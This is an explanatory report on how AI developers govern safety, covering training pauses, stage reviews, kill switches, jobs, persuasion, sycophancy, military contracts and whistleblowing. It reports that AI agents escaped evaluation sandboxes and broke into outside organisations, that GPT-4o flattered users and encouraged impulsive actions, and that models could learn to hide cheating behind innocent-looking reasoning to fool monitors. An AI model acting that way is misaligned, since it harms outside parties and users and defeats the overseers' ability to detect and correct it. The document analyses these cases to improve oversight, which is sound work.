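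Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* shows that the August measures went beyond the two-week pause. OpenAI also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It assessed workloads one by one before letting them resume, and many of Astra's were still waiting when the two weeks ended. Amelia Glaese, who runs research and safety, said teams would have to wait "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Requiring an assessment is better than setting a fixed date, because a team can't meet the requirement just by waiting.

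But OpenAI decided for itself when it had met its conditions. The September incident happened about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, which suggests the company had trusted its containment too soon. When training resumed on October 1, the models no longer had internet access, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

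Anthropic also stopped some of its work over the summer. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured cyber evaluations. A month later, it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

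On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next training run from November to January, or later if its safety and security work was still unsatisfactory. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the company wanted time to protect its technology from theft and make its models behave more reliably. It reassigned some technical employees to this work and continued its smaller research projects. It also postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, and limited internal use of one model while it continued testing.

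Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. That makes the delay better evidence of caution than OpenAI's pauses, which came after models had broken out. But it may have set Anthropic back less than it seems, because the company had announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, three weeks earlier.

When Anthropic trains a model that advances the company's capabilities, it will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using the model to help develop a more powerful one. Researchers will examine the model during that time. Without the wait, a model with a hidden fault could start writing training code on its first day and pass the fault to its successor before anyone found it, a danger that a launch review can't address.

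Fourteen days is short for this work. METR had about that long (10 business days) with Claude Opus 5.5 and called its evaluation preliminary. Amodei proposed an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days with mandatory independent testing, so Anthropic's own wait is a trial at roughly a fifth of the length he would like. If only one company waited 90 days, it would fall behind its rivals, which is presumably why he wants a rule that applies to everyone.

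### Reviews between the stages

OpenAI now divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves from one to the next. OpenAI described the stages in its post of November 18:

1. *Research.* The company trains and tests the model in a sandbox. It can't yet be sure of the model's alignment, so it depends mostly on containment and monitoring. Frontier models train without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out so that staff can find the gaps.
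2. *Internal deployment.* Employees use the model for practical work. According to IT之家, they can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. OpenAI now relies more on alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring, and watches especially for models that evade security limits or send sensitive data out.
3. *External deployment.* The model becomes available to people and organisations outside the company.

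The review between research and internal deployment may be the hardest. A model trained in a sealed environment has had no chance to misuse Slack or the company's code, so its record in training is weak evidence of how it will use them. Staff use is also riskier than public use for some dangers, such as sabotage of OpenAI's research, because most customers can't give a model access to OpenAI's systems. The reviewers could respond by granting access in smaller steps, such as letting the model read code for a few weeks before letting it change any.

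OpenAI wants several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose there are four, and each fails to stop 1 dangerous action in 10. If they fail independently, only 1 action in 10,000 gets past all four:

(1/10)⁴ = 1/10,000

If a single fault disables all four layers in 1 case out of 100, the overall failure rate is about 1 in 100, and the quality of each one hardly matters. One lesson in OpenAI's incident report is that security controls have to be independent of one another. Reviewers should therefore ask what could disable several layers at once, as well as how good each one is.

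### Safety cases for training

A model can change a great deal during the research stage, so a review at the end of that stage may also come too late. On September 29, OpenAI proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express's summary, a developer would need a safety case before continuing a frontier run, arguing from evidence that the training, containment and monitoring were all good enough.

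The training measures are meant to avoid rewarding bad behaviour. AI agents and people check the training data, and the graders that score the model's work penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. These graders must not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise the model could learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while still cheating, and monitors that read the reasoning would miss the cheating. The developer also tracks how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and blocks the run if the rate reaches set levels.

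To test containment, the developer first analyzes the safety of the exercise, then uses intermediate versions of the model in training to attack the sandbox and every service the model could reach. It tests with intermediate versions because a sandbox that was strong enough for an earlier version may not contain later ones.

OpenAI recommends live monitoring with high recall, meaning it catches nearly all real cases. A serious alert would reach someone on call and automatically pause the run before it does harm. The developer would keep records of agents' actions that nobody, including the agents, could alter.

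High recall usually means more false alarms. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent tasks a day, one of which is dangerous, and its monitor wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless tasks. Staff would then see about 100 false alarms for each real one. If every alert paused a run, researchers would soon press for a less sensitive monitor. It therefore makes sense to check each alert with slower, more careful systems first, as OpenAI does with AI investigators that read the whole sequence of events.

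The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI said that safety cases are hard to make rigorous because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments about deploying a system. A system changes constantly during training, so a developer would have to keep revising the argument or leave a large margin for abilities the system might gain next.

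By November, OpenAI had begun to enforce a version of this. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. A central service called Control Room gives each job an identity number, and the software that runs the model keeps checking with Control Room that the job may continue. When a job is ordered to stop, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, requests to the models are refused until it works again. The researcher's own code can keep running, but it can do much less without the model.

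Most of the delay comes before those 35 seconds begin. Under its August rules, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the work. An hour would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took more than a day to reach Hugging Face's systems, but a more capable model may need only minutes. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room, or said how often the system has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.

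### Is it still acceptable to learn from failures?

David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, resigned in October 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. The Indian Express reports that his essay criticises OpenAI for relying on iterative deployment. This method depends on learning from things that go wrong, so periodic failures are part of it. If each launch had a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure, 12 launches would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.95¹²). Failures were tolerable when they meant a foolish answer from a chatbot, but Robinson thinks that they no longer are, and that "the time for trial and error is over".

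He wants laboratories to run like nuclear plants or airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that human error can't lead to disaster. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he never knowingly met a colleague who had worked on aeroplane or reactor safety, according to extracts that thezvi quotes. He also wants new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, before anyone builds significantly more capable systems.

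An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". OpenAI does do this, but the pauses in August and September came after failures, which is Robinson's complaint. GPT‑6.1 Astra supports OpenAI's claim better, because staff found its faults in internal tests and customers never received the model.

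Current OpenAI staff disagreed about the company's methods. Joshua Achiam called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct" and said that practices that worked a year earlier were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents. A colleague who posts as roon called iterative deployment "a massive success" and argued that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, the company will have learned this through it.

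Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, said he regretted helping to spread the idea. He wrote that it may have made sense in the days of GPT‑3, but not after many deaths that people have linked to AI. When roon objected, Brundage narrowed his claim. He has no regrets if the term only means getting some real-world experience. He objects to companies releasing products with known flaws when doing so speeds up shipping but not learning.

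AI laboratories can copy some nuclear and aviation safety practices but not others. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail from the records of thousands of similar pumps, but a new AI model has no such record. Karnofsky warned companies not to confuse their early frameworks with the risk management of mature industries. Other practices don't require good statistics. Aviation authorities investigate near-collisions even when both aircraft land safely, and an AI company could already investigate every sandbox escape in the same way.

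Robinson's demand for new science would slow developers far more. He believes nobody yet knows how to align these systems, so waiting for the science would mean an open-ended halt to more capable models. thezvi thinks even the culture Robinson wants would not be enough for superintelligence.

Brundage's distinction is the most useful for judging what OpenAI did before the July attack. OpenAI learned something from the first sandbox escapes that it might not have found out otherwise. Letting the evaluation continue afterwards is much harder to defend, because OpenAI could have stopped, strengthened the sandbox and started again, and still have learned what its models could do.

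## Handling concerns about jobs, manipulation, emotional reliance and military use

Job loss, manipulation, emotional reliance and most military use come from what customers do with a working model over months or years. Tests before release measure little of this, so developers rarely set a threshold at which these concerns would lead them to withhold a model. A sandbox escape is different because it is a single event, and a company can stop work when it happens.

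Such a threshold would also be hard to write. The same ability can often be used for good or harm, since a model that raises money well for a charity could do it equally well for a swindler. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Nearly everyone would call an engineered epidemic a disaster, but an employer who handles twice as many orders without hiring more staff would consider that a success.

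Developers therefore use weaker but more flexible tools. They set usage policies that prohibit customers from using a model in certain ways, and enforce them by closing accounts. They write rules for how a model should respond, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and train and test models against them. They can also change the product around the model, for instance by adding parental controls. And they can measure how people use the model and publish research for governments and employers.

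Some companies also consult the public. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave, and then changed parts of the Model Spec. OpenAI chose the questions and decided which answers to act on.

| Concern | Who handles it | What the company measures | What a result can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Economists | The tasks people give the model, and hiring at some customers | Forecasts and advice to governments |
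| Manipulation | Policy staff and misuse investigators | Suspicious accounts and the audience they reach | Whether an account stays open, and what the model will write |
| Emotional reliance | Model designers and safety staff | Flattery in tests, and signs of distress among users | Whether an update goes out, and how the model answers |
| Military use | Executives who negotiate contracts | Little that outsiders can see | Whether the company signs, and on what terms |

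### How Anthropic measures the effect on jobs

Anthropic's economics team publishes the Economic Index, which has tracked what people use Claude for since February 2025. Each edition used to draw on a sample of conversations from a single week, such as February 5 to 12 for the March edition (Anthropic, 2026), but since June the team has sampled conversations every day.

Claude then does much of the sorting. For the January edition, it answered set questions about anonymised transcripts, such as how complex a task was, how much Claude decided for itself and whether it succeeded (Anthropic, 2026). The team matches each task to the occupation that usually does it to compare usage with official wage data. The team also separates automation, where a user hands over a task with little further input, from augmentation, where the user keeps working on it with Claude.

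If a florist asks Claude to write an advertisement, the Index would count this as marketing work, whether or not the florist would otherwise have paid a marketer. The Index can therefore show what kinds of work Claude does, but not whether anyone lost work as a result.

In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) found that conversations about highly paid work used about twice as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) and had about 1.5 times as many user turns as conversations about low-paid work. Anthropic thinks this looks more like AI supplementing people's work than replacing it, because people stay involved.

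But their involvement may depend on the product. People who write a blog post with Claude in a chat typically go back and forth 13 times. In Claude Code, where users delegate more, a blog post typically takes a single human prompt. If companies move their staff from chat to Claude Code, much of the reassuring involvement could disappear even though the work is the same.

Anthropic also linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, which is slightly below the usual yearly rate of job loss in the US. Of those, 38 per cent blamed AI. Respondents were much more worried about junior colleagues, and over a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose their job above 60 per cent. But the respondents are far from typical. About 30 per cent work in computing and mathematics, compared with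 4 per cent of American workers, and only 12 per cent are women.

### Fewer layoffs than missing vacancies

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, because usage data can't show jobs that employers never advertised. Only two of the companies had eliminated a role and dismissed someone because of automation, according to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), while ten had hired people because of AI. But two thirds said they were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI, and nine had cut contractors. One financial company had dropped well over a hundred contractors abroad.

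Reduced hiring can do a lot of harm before it shows up as unemployment. Suppose a company of 300 people loses 45 a year to retirement and other jobs, and has always replaced them all. If it now replaces only 30, its staff shrinks by just 5 per cent in a year and nobody is dismissed, but it has a third fewer vacancies to fill. People looking for a first job bear most of that loss.

The sample was neither random nor representative, so the two-thirds figure can't be generalized to the whole economy. Companies that pay for Claude have probably changed their hiring more than most. They may also prefer to describe a job cut as a vacancy they left unfilled.

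Anthropic found a similar pattern among its own staff. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents working interactively with staff logged six hours for every hour employees worked, and that juniors made up a smaller share of technical hires. That share fell from 27 to 9 per cent, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Anthropic's technical departments were still growing, but the company would have had to triple its technical hiring to take on as many juniors as before. About a third of its machine learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI.

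Anthropic roughly halved its estimate of AI's effect on productivity after measuring how often Claude fails at tasks, as The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) contrasted the same edition of the Index with Amodei's warning that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent within five years. The Index describes what people did in late 2025, so it doesn't contradict his forecast. Anthropic still deserves credit for publishing data that makes its chief executive's warning look less urgent, especially given the complaints that OpenAI held back unwelcome economic findings.

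The findings have much less influence on what Anthropic sells. Anthropic says the data should inform decisions by workers, employers and policymakers, but doesn't mention its own decisions about releases. This is defensible, since an employer could buy a similar model from a competitor, and a government can tax, retrain and insure people in ways that a software company can't. But Anthropic could find severe damage to junior hiring and still have no rule requiring it to do anything except publish the findings.

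### Political rules and influence operations

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it thought the risk didn't fit the framework's criteria, so it now relies mainly on usage rules to address it. It forbids customers to use its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. Its Model Spec also bars models from helping with targeted manipulation of political views, but allows them to write persuasive political text for a general audience.

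Anthropic used to ban campaign and lobbying content too. In August 2025 it narrowed the ban to uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes or target particular voters. A small charity can now ask Claude to help it lobby for a new law, which seems sensible. But staff now have to judge whether a campaign is deceptive, which takes longer than identifying campaign content.

Investigators look for customers who break these rules in secret. They typically find a group of accounts that post similar material, trace what their users asked the model to do, close the accounts and tell other platforms. OpenAI's first report on influence operations, in May 2024, described five covert campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. OpenAI rated none of them above 2 on a six-point scale of reach, where 1 means a campaign stayed within one community on one platform.

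The scale works well for propaganda that people post in public, because investigators can see who shares it. It is less useful for private conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. A campaign could talk to thousands of people this way without producing any posts that investigators could count.

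### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford or the UK's AI Security Institute, first published their study in June 2026 and later added a follow-up. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

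The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best could win £1,000. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation, and four of them had been world champions.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best from a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
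| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved by about one point, which could have been chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

The AI seems to have won mostly by writing more. It wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell which claims were wrong.

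In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, after a typical gap of ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months. This gives some support to OpenAI's decision to treat persuasion differently from pathogens, since the effects of persuasion mostly fade. But a temporary effect could still swing an election if it lasts until people vote.

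The participants were also paid volunteers who talked to a stranger for a median of 14 minutes, which few voters would do for a campaign. Holding 14-minute conversations with a million people would take about 233,000 hours of labour and cost £7 million at the £30 an hour the debaters earned. AI removes most of that cost, but a campaign would still have to get a million people to answer.

The results suggest that rules against targeting may miss the main danger. When the researchers told the AI to persuade by supplying information, it did so very effectively with a large number of general claims. Developers could instead test how accurate a model's claims are when it argues a political case, and withhold any version that makes up too many. They could also make political replies shorter and slower. This was the only measure in the study that closed the gap, but it would annoy people who only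 want a full answer.

### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT‑4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked good alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably pushed the model towards agreement. Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

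The model generally did well on automated tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, whereas sycophancy put the users themselves at risk.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old one. Users seemed to like the new version. This was the most misleading result, because people like flattery and so the fault improved the test results. A larger test would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

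The warning came from some of the experienced model designers who talk to each new version before launch. They said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers than to the unease of a few experts.

By Sunday, April 27, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. Iterative deployment worked quickly, but only because the fault was obvious enough for users to complain. A milder fault might have gone uncorrected for months.

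OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its review process and promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when the only evidence is a rough measure or an expert's impression. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates first and to announce small updates as well as big ones.

OpenAI's promise to block launches is the closest it has to a release threshold for emotional reliance, and it addresses the mistake the company made in April. Because the promise sets no numerical limit, staff can apply it to problems that nobody knows how to measure, but outsiders can't tell when OpenAI should have blocked an update and didn't. The company could partly fix this by publishing the testers' main objections with each update and explaining why it released the update anyway.

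### Counting users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. In a given week, about 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and another estimate of 0.15 per cent covered heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

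800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

OpenAI's figure of 1.2 million users doesn't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because many people have suicidal thoughts and some of them will mention these to whatever they talk to most. The figure may be much too high. If OpenAI's detection wrongly flagged 1 user in 2,000, about 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be mistakes. The detection could also miss people who hide their intentions.

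OpenAI said it had consulted more than 170 clinicians to improve GPT‑5's answers. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models, six months after the GPT‑4o update exposed the lack of research on reliance in its launch process.

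Reliance also makes a faulty product harder to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT‑4o with GPT‑5 in August 2025, so many people protested that it brought the old model back for paying customers within days. In November, plaintiffs in seven lawsuits accused the company of releasing GPT‑4o too early and blamed it for suicides and delusions. OpenAI began estimating users' ages in January 2026 to give teenagers more protection. It removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT in February.

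The October estimates would be more useful if OpenAI repeated them regularly with the same method. Readers could then see whether the share of users in distress rises after a particular update.

### Meta's automated reviews

Companies change their products far more often than they release new frontier models, and they have to decide which changes need careful review. In May 2025, NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its assessments of privacy and societal risks. Until then, human reviewers had to approve changes to products such as Instagram and WhatsApp. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, along with requirements to meet before launch. The team itself would confirm that it had met them.

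Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that it audits those decisions, and that people would still assess novel or complex issues. A reasonable argument for this is that experts who have to approve every trivial change have less time for the few that matter. However, NPR had seen internal documents in which Meta also considered automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Former employees warned that product teams, whose job is to launch quickly, are poorly placed to judge the risks of their own products.

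Meta's defence depends on recognising a risky change from a questionnaire. The GPT‑4o update shows how hard that can be, since OpenAI had expected a fairly subtle change. Suppose Meta automates the review of 900 changes, nine of which are seriously risky. If auditors check a random 5 per cent of the decisions, they will look at 45 and probably find none of the nine. They would do better to check changes that affect children or reward people for spending more time in the product.

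### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Developers can find it hard to monitor military customers, because much of their work is classified. A developer's main chance to limit military use comes before it signs a contract. Anthropic had held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025. In early 2026, the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* explains that Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its products for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

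Both limits are narrow. The first doesn't cover surveillance of people abroad, and the second doesn't cover weapons that keep a person involved in the decision. Amodei argued in February that current models weren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, so a more reliable model could weaken that objection.

The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use, but that a supplier had no right to decide how the military uses a lawful tool. That argument has some force, because voters can remove a government but not Amodei. But a company may normally choose what it sells, and the legal limits on a weapon can change before the weapon becomes more reliable.

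Beyond cancelling the contract, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and tried to stop all military suppliers from doing business with it. The Trump administration also planned to end the rest of the government's dealings with the company. Anthropic sued in March, and its finance chief told the court that it could lose billions of dollars in sales. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" but refused to pause the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

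Anthropic did better in California, where Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation in March and ruled on August 27 that it was unlawful. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She concluded that officials wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, according to Fortune (2026). By then the designation had made it harder for Anthropic to work with government clients and to compete, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026).

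A week after Anthropic's court victory, a senior Pentagon official said the company was still a designated risk for the department and its suppliers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

Competitors took the work. xAI had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's demand for any lawful use. At the end of February, within hours of the government's move against Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified network, as Tom's Hardware reported. OpenAI said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the wording it published allowed all lawful purposes and barred autonomous weapons only where the law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added clearer language on surveillance,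 and Altman admitted that the hurried deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

Anthropic's refusal is unusually good evidence that a company will accept losses to keep a usage rule. It did much less to limit what the military can do, because the Pentagon could buy similar models elsewhere. Such a limit would work better if several developers put the same wording in their contracts, or if Congress made it law. OpenAI says it will keep its own safeguards running on the classified system and involve staff with security clearances. Those staff could report a forbidden use to the company, but secrecy rules might prevent the company from telling anyone else.

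## Handling disagreement and warnings from staff

Employees of AI developers often know things that outsiders can't check. Staff with clearance to work on a classified network are an extreme case. A company can write in a system card that testers had two weeks with a model and leave out that they asked for four. If someone switches off a monitor to keep a training run on schedule, the published results may look the same as if it had stayed on. Outsiders learned about the unapproved GPT‑4 test in India, and about the computing that the Superalignment team never received before OpenAI dissolved the team, because people inside talked.

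AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, argues that many risks will be visible only to insiders, who therefore need safe ways to raise them. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks staff also have unusual influence, because companies fear that people will leave or refuse to join if they come to see the company as the villain.

### Where an employee can take a warning

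Suppose an engineer finds that a colleague marked a biology evaluation as complete after running half of it. She has six main ways to raise the problem. In the table, SB 53 is California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

| Route | Who receives the warning | Protection | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Her own boss | The company's ban on retaliation; SB 53 for some safety staff | The boss may have ordered the shortcut |
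| Safety lead | A head of safety, or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | The same | The lead may have approved the test |
| Anonymous line | Usually a compliance team | The same, plus anonymity | Few people knew, so colleagues can guess who reported it |
| Board | Directors or a board committee | The same as for a manager | Managers may filter what directors hear, or the launch may come first |
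| Regulator | California's attorney general or a federal agency | SB 53 and other whistleblower laws | Officials may lack the expertise or the power to act in time |
| Public | Journalists, or anyone on social media | Little in the US; some in the EU | She may lose her job, face a lawsuit or reveal a dangerous secret |

A company's own ban on retaliation protects employees less than it seems to. AIWI points out that internal policies usually give employees no right they can enforce in court, and that American technology companies typically keep full discretion to dismiss people. It also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws.

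AIWI suggests that raising a concern internally may therefore increase the risk of retaliation, but the figure doesn't show this. For example, if 95 in 100 whistleblowers reported internally and they made up 90 in 100 retaliation cases, those who reported externally would be about twice as likely to suffer retaliation.

### OpenAI's silence terms and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had agreements forbidding former employees to criticise it for the rest of their lives. Those who refused to sign could lose all the equity they had already earned, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*. Kokotajlo said he gave up equity to stay free to criticise the company, as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported. After Vox's story came out, OpenAI said it would release past employees from the agreements.

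Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter that June, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. At the time, a company that skipped a test it had promised in a voluntary framework would probably not have broken any law.

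The signatories described few specific failures. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that their agreements with the company might have prevented them from saying more. A month later, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally restricted what workers could disclose, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

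The letter asked companies for four things, which AI News listed. By late 2026, developers had met some of them.

- **No enforcement of non-disparagement terms and no retaliation.** OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of developers, that it uses such clauses only in specific cases where both sides agree not to criticise each other. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company promises that no such clause will stop people from raising safety concerns or from revealing that the clause exists.
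- **An anonymous route to boards, regulators and independent experts.** OpenAI opened an anonymous line in April 2024, but its Compliance team helps decide whether a safety concern reaches the board.
- **Freedom to raise concerns in public, with protection for trade secrets.** OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Institute that their agreements can limit public disclosure. Anthropic said its agreements contain no clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns.
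- **No retaliation against people who reveal confidential risk information after other routes fail.** OpenAI (2026) still prohibits current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, apart from disclosures that the law protects.

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, credited the company for dropping its terms. But he warned that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*.

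### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, filled part of the gap in the law. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a problem to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar job who has the authority to investigate or correct it. It also may not use a contract or policy to prevent such reports.

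The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. The act requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so skipping a promised test may now be illegal.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, send monthly updates to anyone who reports one, and inform officers and directors at least every quarter. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that her warning probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons.

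SB 53 leaves out many of the people who might notice a problem. A researcher who trains models and overhears that someone skipped a test may not count as safety staff. California's general whistleblower law, however, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the authorities. SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or to outside assessors such as METR.

### Three developers' policies

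OpenAI first published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and revised it in January 2026. Anthropic published one in December 2025. Google DeepMind has no public policy of its own, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), so its staff rely on Google's code of conduct and internal rules that outsiders can't read.

| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, by its own account in 2025 |
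|---|---|---|---|
| What a report can concern | Misconduct, or any risk of harm from OpenAI's technology | Possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Breaches of law or of the safety framework, other safety concerns, misleading claims |
| Who receives it | For safety concerns, Compliance, which can pass it to senior leaders, SAG or the SSC | A choice that includes the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who doesn't report to that officer | Several offices, the board, or an outside party |
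| Deadlines | For misconduct only: a reply within 2 working days and an update within 30 days | "Promptly" | A reply within 7 days, an update within 30 and an outcome within 90 |

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) separates misconduct from safety concerns. A report of misconduct leads to an investigation, with interviews and a finding. For a safety concern, Compliance asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI writes that this is not a formal investigation, and the policy sets no deadline for it.

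That is reasonable when colleagues disagree about how much risk to accept, because nobody has necessarily done anything wrong. It works less well for the half-finished evaluation, where somebody has to find out what happened. OpenAI treats intentional violations of its safety policies as misconduct, but lists failure to follow the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern. The engineer's report could therefore count as either, depending on whether Compliance thinks her colleague did it on purpose.

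Anthropic's channel covers much less. AIWI notes that the company handles other violations and misconduct under policies it had not published. But Anthropic promises to investigate every report, update its board each quarter even on reports it can't substantiate, and send complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to at least one director.

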